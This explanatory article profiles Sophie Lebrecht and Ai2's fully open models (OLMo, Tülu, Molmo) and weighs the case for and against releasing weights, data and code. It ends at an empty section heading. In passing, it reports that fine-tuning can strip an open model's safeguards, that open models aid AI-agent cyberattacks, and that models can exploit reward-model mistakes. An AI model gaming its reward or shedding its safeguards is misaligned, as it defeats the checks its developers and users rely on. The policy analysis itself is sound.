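# Sophie Lebrecht and the Allen Institute for AI on fully open AI models

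## Sophie Lebrecht's career and her time at the Allen Institute for AI

Sophie Lebrecht is a cognitive neuroscientist and technology executive. From August 2023 until March 2026 she was chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle that builds AI models and publishes the data and code behind them. She argued that nobody can properly explain an AI model's behavior without knowing what data it was trained on, and that developers should therefore release that data as well as the model. She now works on Microsoft's Superintelligence team.

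Lebrecht has said little in print about fully open models. Her one substantial interview is Runtime's *AI2's Sophie Lebrecht*, from early 2024, when she was new to the job. Beyond that, there are only occasional sentences in press announcements. Her colleagues explained Ai2's position more fully, chiefly Ali Farhadi, the chief executive, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead the institute's work on language models. They may well have agreed with her on most points, but their statements are not evidence of what she thinks.

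### Ai2 and the vocabulary of open models

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014. His company Vulcan and later his estate funded it. According to GeekWire, the Seattle technology news site, its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. The foundation launched publicly in August 2025. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia also back a five-year, $152 million project at Ai2 to build open models for scientific research. The institute had about 200 staff in early 2026.

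Much of the institute's reputation comes from its language models, which are programs that read and write text. They process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They store what the model has learned, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. The material it learns from is its training data. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and behave as its developers intend. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout this process.

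People can use a closed model only through its maker's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its maker keeps the training data, and usually the training code, private. Ai2 reserves the term "fully open" for a model that comes with its weights, training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation tools. If a fully open model answers a hard exam question correctly, people can search its training data for that exam. Someone who has only a model's weights can ask it more questions or alter it, but has no direct way to find out whether the exam was in the training data.

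Few people in the industry use these words so strictly, and many call a model "open source" when only its weights are available. In a statement for a US Senate forum on AI, Farhadi called the terms murky and described open and closed as the ends of a spectrum. He reserved "open" for models released in full, including their training data. Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024) made the same distinction between Ai2 and Meta, which released its models' code and sometimes their weights, but not the data. Ai2's main releases are OLMo, a family of fully open language models; Tülu, a set of data, code and recipes for post-training; and Molmo, a family of models that take images as well as text.

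### Research on visual perception

Lebrecht studied human vision before moving into AI. She earned an undergraduate degree in psychology at the University of Glasgow and then a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at Brown University. The Online News Association's speaker profile, *Sophie Lebrecht*, dates the doctorate to 2011, though her dissertation is dated 2012.

People tend to find faces of another race harder to tell apart than faces of their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In an early paper, *Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias*, Lebrecht, Pierce and colleagues (2009) examined whether this effect contributes to racial bias by testing whether reducing it through training would also weaken people's unconscious negative associations. They recruited 20 white volunteers in Victoria, Canada, and showed them all the same African American faces,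 equally often, over five sessions. Ten learned to recognise the faces as individuals, each labelled with its own letter, while the other ten only sorted faces by race.

Before and after the training, the volunteers took a word test. They saw a face, then a string of letters, and had to judge whether the string was a real English word. The researchers interpreted being slower to recognise "love" than "hate" after seeing an African American face as a sign of a negative association. The volunteers as a whole showed that gap at the start. After training, it was no longer statistically significant in the group that had learned individual faces, but it persisted in the group that had sorted faces by race. In the first group, the people who improved most at telling faces apart also tended to show the largest drop in bias. Improvement at telling faces apart accounted for 55% of the variation in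 bias change in that group, compared with 5% in the sorting group.

Lebrecht and her colleagues concluded that they had established a causal link. Ten people per group is a small sample for such a strong claim, and in their results section they compared each group with its own earlier score but did not directly test whether bias fell further in one group than in the other. They acknowledged the small sample and presented perception as one of many contributors to bias. Later work gives some reason for caution about adults. *Individuating multiple (not one) persons reduces implicit racial bias* (2022) describes efforts to reduce implicit bias in adults as having had limited success, and points to better results with children, including from this kind of training.

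Her dissertation was on a different question, whether people react emotionally to objects that seem neutral. Psychologists use "valence" to mean how pleasant or unpleasant something appears, and most had studied it with strong examples such as guns and roses. In *Micro-valences*, Lebrecht, Bar and colleagues (2012) proposed that mugs, clocks and chairs also have a faint valence, and that the visual system computes it automatically while recognising the object. In their account, it comes partly from shape and surface (people tend to prefer curved things to jagged ones) and partly from remembered experience. In one of their studies, people rated telephones that looked like bedroom phones more positively than ones that looked like office phones. Such ratings were consistent across people, which suggests they were not just noise around a neutral point.

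*Micro-valences* is a perspective article, so it argues for a theory and reports no new experiment in full. Lebrecht described more of the evidence in a Live Science column, *Making Decisions at the Speed of Sight*. In experiments she ran with colleagues, people choosing between objects more often picked those with a positive valence, even when the objects were scrambled pictures or unfamiliar shapes. Brain scans showed effects of valence in regions that process only visual information. When asked whether scientists had now figured out aesthetics, Lebrecht said no. Research on the idea has continued. *Exploring the Role of Micro-Valence in Conscious Perception* had 149 people judge 120 pictures of everyday objects, to see whether they liked objects they found similar to a similar degree.

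### Neon Labs

The research had a clear commercial use, because people browsing videos online choose among small still images, often in a fraction of a second, and publishers want their clicks. In *Can Neural Signals for Visual Preference Predict Real-World Choices?*, Lebrecht and Tarr (2012) explained that for laboratory findings to be useful here, software would have to estimate the valence of any image quickly, without involving a person or a scanner. They were already building such software. In 2012, Lebrecht, a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Neon with Michael Tarr, a vision scientist there, and became its chief executive.

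Neon's product chose the most appealing frame of a video as its thumbnail. Carnegie Mellon University (2013), in *Carnegie Mellon video thumb selection startup, Neon, secures VC Seed funding*, announced backing from True Ventures and other investors, several of whom had taught Lebrecht on a National Science Foundation course for scientists starting companies. In a pilot test, Neon's thumbnails drew more clicks than ones a web designer had picked, and beat random frames by a wider margin, though the announcement gave no figures. Rea (2015), in *World Economic Forum Selects CMU BrainHub Startup as Technology Pioneer*, put the gain in clicks at 16 to 34 percent. Both articles are the university's own publicity for a company that licensed technology from it, so the reported gains warrant some caution.

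### Xnor.ai, Apple and Ai2

Lebrecht left Neon in January 2017 and joined Xnor.ai that October, according to The Org's *Sophie Lebrecht*, a business directory entry and the only source for the exact months. Xnor.ai grew out of research at Ai2 and the University of Washington, and Farhadi was one of its founders. The company made AI models small and efficient enough to run on cameras, cars and drones, while most such models at the time needed a connection to a data centre. Built In's *Xnor.ai* lists privacy among the selling points, since the data never has to leave the device. Lebrecht started as director of operations and rose to senior vice president of strategy and operations.

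Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 for an estimated $200 million. Farhadi then led machine learning efforts at Apple, and Lebrecht worked there as a machine learning manager. Farhadi returned to Ai2 as chief executive on July 31, 2023, according to GeekWire, and Lebrecht followed in August. By then the two had worked together for most of six years. Lebrecht told Runtime that she came because she thought Ai2 was well placed to lead the open-source AI movement.

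Lebrecht was Ai2's chief operating officer, a job that usually involves running an organisation day to day and leaving the research to others. The public description of her work there comes from a post by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, welcoming her to his company. He credited her with scaling Ai2's operations and its open-source efforts but gave little detail. One specific example of her work is from 2025, when Ai2 and the cloud company Cirrascale began to offer Ai2's models through an API, which lets other firms use a model in their software without running it themselves. TechIntelPro published her statement that the AI community had been asking for this since the first releases.

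The institute grew more visible in these years. When Farhadi left, he counted more than 300 models and other releases, with over 33 million downloads. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to Lebrecht. Research teams under Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna made the scientific decisions in OLMo and Molmo.

### The departures of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff that Farhadi was stepping down. Lebrecht was leaving too. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months. He said Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Asked why Farhadi could not do that at Ai2, Hilf said that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable funds.

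The expense Hilf described comes mostly from building very large models, and closed developers bear it too. But a company can earn the money back by selling access. A nonprofit that gives away the model, the data and the recipe has little to sell and depends on donors, so the supply of fully open models at the frontier also depends on donors.

Later that month GeekWire reported that Farhadi, Hajishirzi, Krishna and Lebrecht were going to Microsoft to work under Suleyman, whose Superintelligence team had started the previous November. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the team's purpose as building safer, more human-centred frontier models. Microsoft also wanted to rely less on OpenAI. GeekWire added a second explanation for the exits. Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation said the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its overall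 annual grant to Ai2 with awards for specific proposals, and was likely to favour practical applications over building open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies, which does not contradict the report about how the money would arrive. Hilf said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. Both explanations concern Farhadi and the researchers who build models, and neither Hilf nor GeekWire gave a reason specific to Lebrecht.

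In May GeekWire found that more people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft than first reported. At least ten were now there, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld and other core members of the OLMo team. An Ai2 spokesperson described "a small number of departures". That is fair as a share of 200 staff, but it understates the loss because these people knew best how to build the institute's flagship model. Noah Smith, who leads the $152 million project, stayed.

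Ai2 has continued to work openly. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive and still held the post in September. Some of the new money is for applied work. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported a grant for adapting one of Google's weather models to long-range climate projection, and Ai2 plans to publish the training code. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* that it had released a fully open research agent, a model that searches for information and works through a question in many steps. The model has 4 billion weights, which is far smaller than the extreme scale Hilf was discussing.

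No statement by Lebrecht about openness has surfaced since she joined Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August supporting open-weight models, arguing that outside researchers can examine them and find their flaws, and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In 2024, Lebrecht had argued that researchers should have the training data as well as the weights.

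## Lebrecht's argument for open models and the case for restricting them

Lebrecht made her case in the interview with Runtime, about a month after Ai2 released the first OLMo. Excerpts ran in a newsletter, Runtime's *Why open GenAI is safe GenAI*, alongside news of Anthropic's Claude 3 and of an outage at Meta that Tuesday, which puts it on March 5, 2024. The interviewer mentioned that some people in debates over regulation thought open models shouldn't be allowed, and asked how Ai2 was working on the problem. Much of the argument comes from her answer. She was speaking informally, so the order here is a reconstruction:

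1. Companies put generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images on request, into wide use before anyone understood it. Inventors usually come to understand a technology first and spread it afterwards.
2. Researchers who want to explain why a model behaves as it does need to know what data it learned from. A permissive licence for the model does not give them that.
3. Nobody yet knows how to evaluate generative AI properly. If an older system identified a red ball in a picture, anyone could check the answer. Whether a chatbot gave an appropriate reply depends on the task and on the person asking.
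4. People are discussing how to control these models before scientists know how to evaluate them, so regulation has to draw on that science. The science will move faster if more researchers can work with the data and code.
5. If a few companies do all the development, too few people will learn how the technology works. Society needs many experts who can respond when someone misuses it.

She concluded that the field needs open access to models, datasets, training code and training logs, and that this access would speed up research and make AI safer.

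Lebrecht was right to qualify her historical claim with a "maybe". Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it acts until 1971. In the meantime, doctors could still test whether it relieved pain and what harm it did. People can evaluate something they cannot explain, but Lebrecht treated evaluation and explanation as if one depended on the other. Her demand for training data is strongest where the aim is explanation. The data can sometimes help with evaluation too, such as by showing whether the test questions were in the training data. But they do not settle whether a chatbot gave appropriate advice to a distressed teenager. Judging that requires agreed standards and many observed conversations, which outsiders can also collect from a closed model, on whatever terms its owner allows.

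Her comments on regulation could mean that lawmakers should wait for the science, or that scientists should help them write the rules now. Either way, the ignorance she described is also a reason not to release model weights. If nobody can evaluate a model well enough to regulate it, nobody can be very confident that its weights are safe to publish, and a developer cannot take them back afterwards.

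### The case against releasing weights

Less than four weeks before the newsletter, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped found modern AI, had called for regulators to stop companies open-sourcing large models. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) reported his speech at a Toronto conference in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*. Hinton thought it was too late to slow AI down and instead wanted a huge effort to keep it from bad actors. He likened open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain, because bad actors could fine-tune the models, which means training them a little further on a small amount of new data to change what they do.

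He explained the economics in a talk that August, which Buntz (2024) covered in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*. Training a large model can cost more than $100 million, which hardly any criminal group could afford. Once a company publishes the weights, criminals get the trained model for free and pay only for fine-tuning.

Developers also lose control of a model once they release it openly. A company that runs a closed model on its computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and if it discovers a dangerous ability, it can change the model for everyone at once. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone has already downloaded. The only safeguard left is the model's tendency to refuse, which comes mostly from post-training and can be removed by further training.

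Stephen Casper and colleagues have made some progress on that last problem. In work covered by Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), they kept dangerous material out of an open model's training data, which made the model less able to produce harmful information, with little loss of other abilities. This approach suits dangers that depend on specific knowledge, but it would probably help less with hacking, because hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

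Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, worried instead about publishing the science itself. He explained why in a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) quoted on March 6, just after OpenAI made it public. If AI suddenly improved very fast (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment.

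Hinton's and Sutskever's objections apply to different parts of a fully open release. The criminals Hinton described need the weights and would have little use for the enormous training dataset. The developer Sutskever feared would care more about the training code, data and logs. So if a company already plans to publish its weights, also publishing the training data, as Lebrecht wanted, adds little to the danger Hinton described. It could add to the danger Sutskever described, but only if the published recipe contains something that a well-funded developer doesn't already know.

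### Lebrecht's reply about bad actors

Lebrecht raised the bad-actor objection herself. She replied that society would need people with the expertise to respond, and that restricting development to a small group of companies would not produce enough of them. This is a reasonable answer to the question of who will have the skill to defend against bad actors. Someone who has only used a company's chatbot has learned little about how training shapes a model, and governments would be poorly placed to oversee AI companies if everyone with that knowledge worked for them.

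Hinton's objection was about what attackers gain, and Lebrecht did not say whether any particular release would add to the harm they can do. Thousands of defenders could learn from a release and the public could still be worse off, especially in the short run. Criminals can start using a model the day it appears, while training an expert takes years. She also did not consider options between open release and closed models. For example, companies could give vetted outside researchers much deeper access to closed models, which would spread some of the expertise without releasing the weights to everyone.

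Policy researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, described a framework for assessing it in TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024), recorded around the time of Lebrecht's interview. He considered each threat separately because the marginal risk varies. For biological weapons, it depends largely on how much a language model adds to what a determined person can find in a library. Open image generators were already worsening the problem of fake sexual images of real people.

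Cyberattacks now offer the best evidence on both sides. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reported the findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Since September, attackers had been taking software made for authorised security testing and running it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave attackers no capability they could not have got elsewhere. The agency thought standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

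A defender of open models can fairly point out that the methods were old and that some attackers used closed models through resellers. But price and scale also matter. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years, and the agency saw an "uplift in capability" in tools of this kind. Nobody can cut off access to an open model the way a company can close a reseller's accounts after discovering it.

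The British findings also pose a problem for Lebrecht's reply. If basic security would stop most of these attacks, the people who most need help are those who maintain ordinary computer networks. They have to close off unprotected systems and delete forgotten keys, and a language model's training data wouldn't help them do that. The experts she had in mind matter more for problems inside the models, such as working out why a model behaves dangerously.

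AI is helping defenders too. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said AI allowed people to find and fix software flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a single month. Horne was talking about AI in general, so his remarks don't show how much open models help defenders. His colleague David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defence is still immature. In September, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* had explained that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. An obvious reason for at least some of this difference is that defenders have to keep their systems running, while an attacker loses little if an agent breaks something.

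A joint report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes a larger jump in what open-weight models can do. According to an American AI developer whom the chairmen did not name, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, without human help. The developer said it was on par with Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The chairmen added that anyone could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited breaches that autumn at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a model from DeepSeek, another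 Chinese company.

The chairmen were arguing for action against Chinese models, and the unnamed developer is presumably a competitor of Zhipu. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. The Korean case is weaker evidence, since nobody has shown that the attacker would have failed with other tools.

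These reports are compatible with the British one, which described the attacks seen so far, not the most that a model could do. No open model came close to this ability when Lebrecht spoke in March 2024. The marginal risk of a release depends on the model's capability, so a judgement that earlier open models did little harm does not automatically apply to Zhipu's. Lebrecht's reply has the same limitation, because it argues for openness in general and gives no way to decide when a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

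### Ai2's submissions and US policy

Ai2 had put a similar case to Congress before Lebrecht's interview. At the seventh Senate forum on AI, which Ai2 (2023) covered in its December newsletter, Farhadi told senators that "closed and safe are not synonyms". He was right that a company can't make a model safe just by keeping it closed, but this doesn't answer Hinton's objection that publishing the weights creates a danger of its own. Farhadi also said that, when it could, Ai2 released its models under a licence that restricted how people used them. Such a licence may restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but criminals can ignore it.

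Farhadi was more definite than Lebrecht about when to regulate. He called regulation of explainability premature because researchers don't yet know why AI systems make certain decisions, and he asked the government to speed up that research by rewarding openness. He wanted public investment in computing, data and, above all, evaluation. As evidence that openness works, he cited ELMo, a language model that Ai2 released in 2018 with its code, weights and a detailed paper. Other researchers went on to surpass it. This is good evidence that openness speeds up progress, but anyone who shares Hinton's fears about more capable models might count it as an argument against openness.

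He also asked for legal protection for developers. In his view, training on copyrighted work is at minimum fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. But authors can find their work in a published dataset and complain, which a developer can avoid by keeping the data secret. The law therefore discourages the disclosure that Lebrecht called for. Ai2 had a direct stake in this because it published large datasets collected from the web.

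In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report on powerful general-purpose models that could be used for harmful as well as useful purposes. The agency considered restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and simply promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time".

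The law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency reached this conclusion by asking about marginal risk. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that agency staff found marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify and said they could offer little insight into future models. The advice came from a Biden administration agency and addressed the evidence in 2024. It gave Ai2 useful support but left the government free to decide differently about a more dangerous model.

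By the following spring, Ai2 was putting more weight on national competition. DeepSeek had just released a strong model with open weights, and in GeekWire's *Open source will win*, Farhadi celebrated it as proof that openness would prevail. On March 19, 2025, Ai2 (2025) sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked the government to fund American institutions that share models, data and code, and to avoid burdensome requirements on open-source AI. It warned that over-regulation would send breakthroughs overseas. Ai2's announcement of the submission doesn't discuss misuse. The request about regulation also went further than Lebrecht had gone when she spoke to Runtime. She had asked for regulation to be informed by science but had not called for less of it.

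The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, included some of what Ai2 wanted. Nathan Lambert, who had co-written the Ai2 submission, reviewed the plan in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. The administration let developers decide whether to release a model, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open ones. It proposed better access to computing for academics and startups, and acknowledged that rigorous research often requires a model's training data as well as its weights. Lambert welcomed most of this. He also thought the plan made an immediate ban on Chinese models unlikely.

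Since then, Chinese models have moved to the centre of the debate. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, released their report on November 20 and announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They examined companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They compared American companies' use of Chinese models to the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks.

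Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations in the report. They come from two committee chairmen and are not law. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative to give companies a domestic alternative at a similar price.

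An American alternative would ease the worry about depending on China, but it would do little to prevent misuse. A criminal can download American weights and strip out their safeguards as easily as with Chinese ones. The chairmen also found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Lebrecht wanted training data for a similar reason, because testing a model from the outside reveals only part of what it has learned. An American open-weight model would have a more trusted maker, but outsiders still couldn't inspect its training data.

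## Fully open or open-weight: what Ai2 released with OLMo, Tülu and Molmo

Lebrecht complained to Runtime that companies release models under open licences without letting anyone see "what's under the hood". The table below compares what outsiders receive with a closed model, a typical open-weight model and Olmo 3.1 32B, the largest current Olmo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what Ai2 published with the model, and Ai2's model card, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, gives the licence.

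| | Closed model | Typical open-weight model | Olmo 3.1 32B | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Run the model privately, fine-tune it, study its internal workings |
| Training data | No | No, or a brief description | Yes | Search for test questions, look for the origin of an error, retrain without some of the documents |
| Training code | No | Usually not | Yes | Repeat the training or change one step of it |
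| Checkpoints | No | Rarely | Yes | Find out when an ability or a fault appeared |
| Evaluation tools | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Rerun the developer's tests with the same settings |
| Licence | Terms of service | Varies; some restrict use | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Know what they may change, sell or pass on |

These pieces are more useful together. A checkpoint shows what a model could do at one point in its training, and the data show what text it had been trained on by then. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (*OLMo*, 2024) published enough about the first OLMo for outsiders to reconstruct every batch of training text in order. A researcher could go back to a checkpoint from before a fault appeared, remove suspect documents and train again from there. Only its developer can run that experiment on an ordinary open-weight model.

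### OLMo

Ai2 released the first OLMo in February 2024. The main version had 7 billion weights (7B) and was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of text from Dolma, a dataset Ai2 had assembled from public sources. Dolma was 82% web pages and 13% computer code. The rest was Reddit posts, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. Willison noted at the time that the model and code were under the Apache licence, while the data was under Ai2's own licence.

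OLMo 7B averaged 69.3 on eight tests of common sense and basic science, just behind the 70.5 of Meta's Llama 2 7B. The comparison left out Mistral 7B, a stronger open-weight model released the previous autumn. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledged that other groups had already released models with their data and code, including Pythia and BLOOM. But Pythia's 6.9B model averaged only 63.0 on the same tests, so OLMo brought the performance of models this open much closer to that of the models people were using. Ai2 also hoped to spare others from repeating its work. According to Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model*, Ai2 compared the emissions from a typical training run to those of nine American homes over a year.

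The next generation, OLMo 2, had 7B, 13B and 32B versions trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes them as competitive with open-weight models of similar size from Alibaba, Google and Meta. Ai2 called the 32B version, released in March 2025, the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Both were among OpenAI's cheaper models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was two years old by then.

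Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in 7B and 32B versions. Its pre-training dataset, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of them from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult content, foreign languages and poor text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. Ai2 published both the final mix and the larger pool it was drawn from, so other researchers can make a different selection and see what changes.

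Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to science, mathematics and code when selecting training data for Olmo 3. They credit this for much of the model's improvement in those subjects and blame it for slightly worse scores on general knowledge. With an open-weight model, outsiders might notice the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses but could only guess at the cause.

Training the 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at market rates, which covers the computing for that run but not the experiments that produced the recipe. They then extended the last stage of training by three weeks to make Olmo 3.1.

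The reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 beat its main rival, the open-weight Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had trained on about six times as many tokens, on 7 of 16 tests. Olmo scored 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9 on a 2025 mathematics competition, but 57.5 to Qwen's 67.3 on graduate-level science questions. Its largest lead, 68.1 to 37.3, was on IFBench, Ai2's own test of following precise instructions. A newer Qwen model of the same size, which also handles images, beat Olmo on 11 of the 16 tests.

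At this size, a fully open model could perform nearly as well as the open-weight models of 2025, though the strongest open-weight models are much larger. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, acknowledged in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that "these aren't huge models". He thought fully open models had to compete on performance to remain viable, and could not just replicate what others had released 6 to 12 months earlier.

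Part of Olmo 3's training is also harder to trace than the release suggests. Much of its post-training data is worked reasoning written by other models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Anyone can read these examples, but nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek can look up what those models were trained on. The Olmo team removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, so it evidently expected such models to pass on political values as well as reasoning skills. That filter would miss any influence the team didn't know to look for.

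In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that combines attention with recurrent layers. Attention, which most language models use, lets a model look back at any earlier part of the text. Recurrent layers keep a running summary and need less computation on long texts. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. In October Ai2 published new software for training much larger models, but by November it had not announced an Olmo 4. Also in October, Ai2 released AstaBrief, an 8B model that writes scientific reports. It described AstaBrief as "open-weights", the label it usually contrasts with its own approach.

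### Tülu

Post-training does much to determine how a chatbot answers, and companies have been especially secretive about it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, checked the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None had released its post-training data. Tülu 3 was an attempt to publish a complete recipe that performed as well as the secret ones. It has four stages:

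1. **Collecting prompts.** The team gathered questions and tasks from public datasets, wrote new ones with the help of other models, and removed those that overlapped with its tests. It rejected ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the people in them had never agreed to their use for training.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate good answers to about 940,000 prompts.
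3. **Preference tuning.** The model sees two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.
4. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a request for exactly three paragraphs. It gets a reward only when the program finds the result correct.

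Developers had usually run the last stage with a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people would like an answer. The model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A program that compares a number with the right answer is much harder to exploit. But the method only suits tasks with a clear test of success, so it doesn't solve the evaluation problem that worried Lebrecht.

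The largest version, Tülu 3 405B, came out in January 2025. In Ai2's own tests, it averaged 80.7, against 81.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 75.9 for DeepSeek V3. Much of its lead over DeepSeek came from safety tests, which mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Without them, Tülu averaged 80.0 and DeepSeek 79.0. The final training stage raised Tülu's score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 59.9 to 67.3, but DeepSeek scored 72.5.

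All of this was post-training. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Meta has not published the data behind it. If Tülu 3 405B repeats a false claim, a researcher can search the post-training data for it. If it isn't there, it probably came from Meta's data, which the researcher can't search. Lambert and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many of the mathematics and programming examples. Ai2 has since used the same sequence of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, with some of the same prompts. Olmo 3 doesn't depend on Llama, but it still depends on text written by other companies' models.

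### Molmo

Many open vision models learned from captions that closed models wrote. In this form of distillation, a developer has a system such as GPT-4V describe a large set of pictures, then trains a new model to produce similar descriptions. The method works well, but it doesn't show anyone how to build such a model without a closed one to copy. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to avoid distillation. Lebrecht is a co-author, though the author list doesn't show what she contributed.

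The team needed long, detailed captions, but people who type descriptions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and they might paste in text from a chatbot. So the team asked people to describe each picture aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, and the recordings served as evidence that a person had described it. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model that could not see the images turned each picture's transcripts into a caption. The captions, for 712,000 images, averaged 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a widely used older dataset.

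Other workers marked objects in pictures, producing 2.3 million examples that pair a phrase with points in an image. Molmo learned from these to count by pointing at each object in turn. The team also generated data by computer, including 826,000 pictures of clocks labelled with the time.

Molmo's largest version, with 72 billion weights, had the highest average score on academic tests in the team's comparison and came second to GPT-4o in a study of people's preferences. It was built on Qwen2 72B, whose training data Alibaba has not published. Ai2 also built smaller versions on its own OLMo models, but even these mostly used an image-processing component from OpenAI whose training data are private. Deitke and colleagues got similar results with an open replacement and promised a version in which all the training data would be public.

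The same division continues in Molmo 2, a version that also handles video, which Ai2 released in December 2025. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 4B and 8B versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and a 7B version built on OLMo. It reports a score of 38.4 for pointing to things in videos, compared with 20.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had designed new tests for this task. Ai2 described the whole family as having fully open weights, data and code. For the two Qwen-based versions, this is true by Ai2's own strict standard only of the image and video training, because Qwen3 itself is only open-weight.

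Some of Molmo 2's data contains wording and reasoning from a closed model, although Clark and colleagues write that they built all their data without distilling from proprietary models. For 140,000 questions about videos, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the first answer from a written caption, and a person then accepted it or asked for changes. Claude never saw the videos, so Molmo 2 did not copy its visual abilities.

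### The dispute over the word "open"

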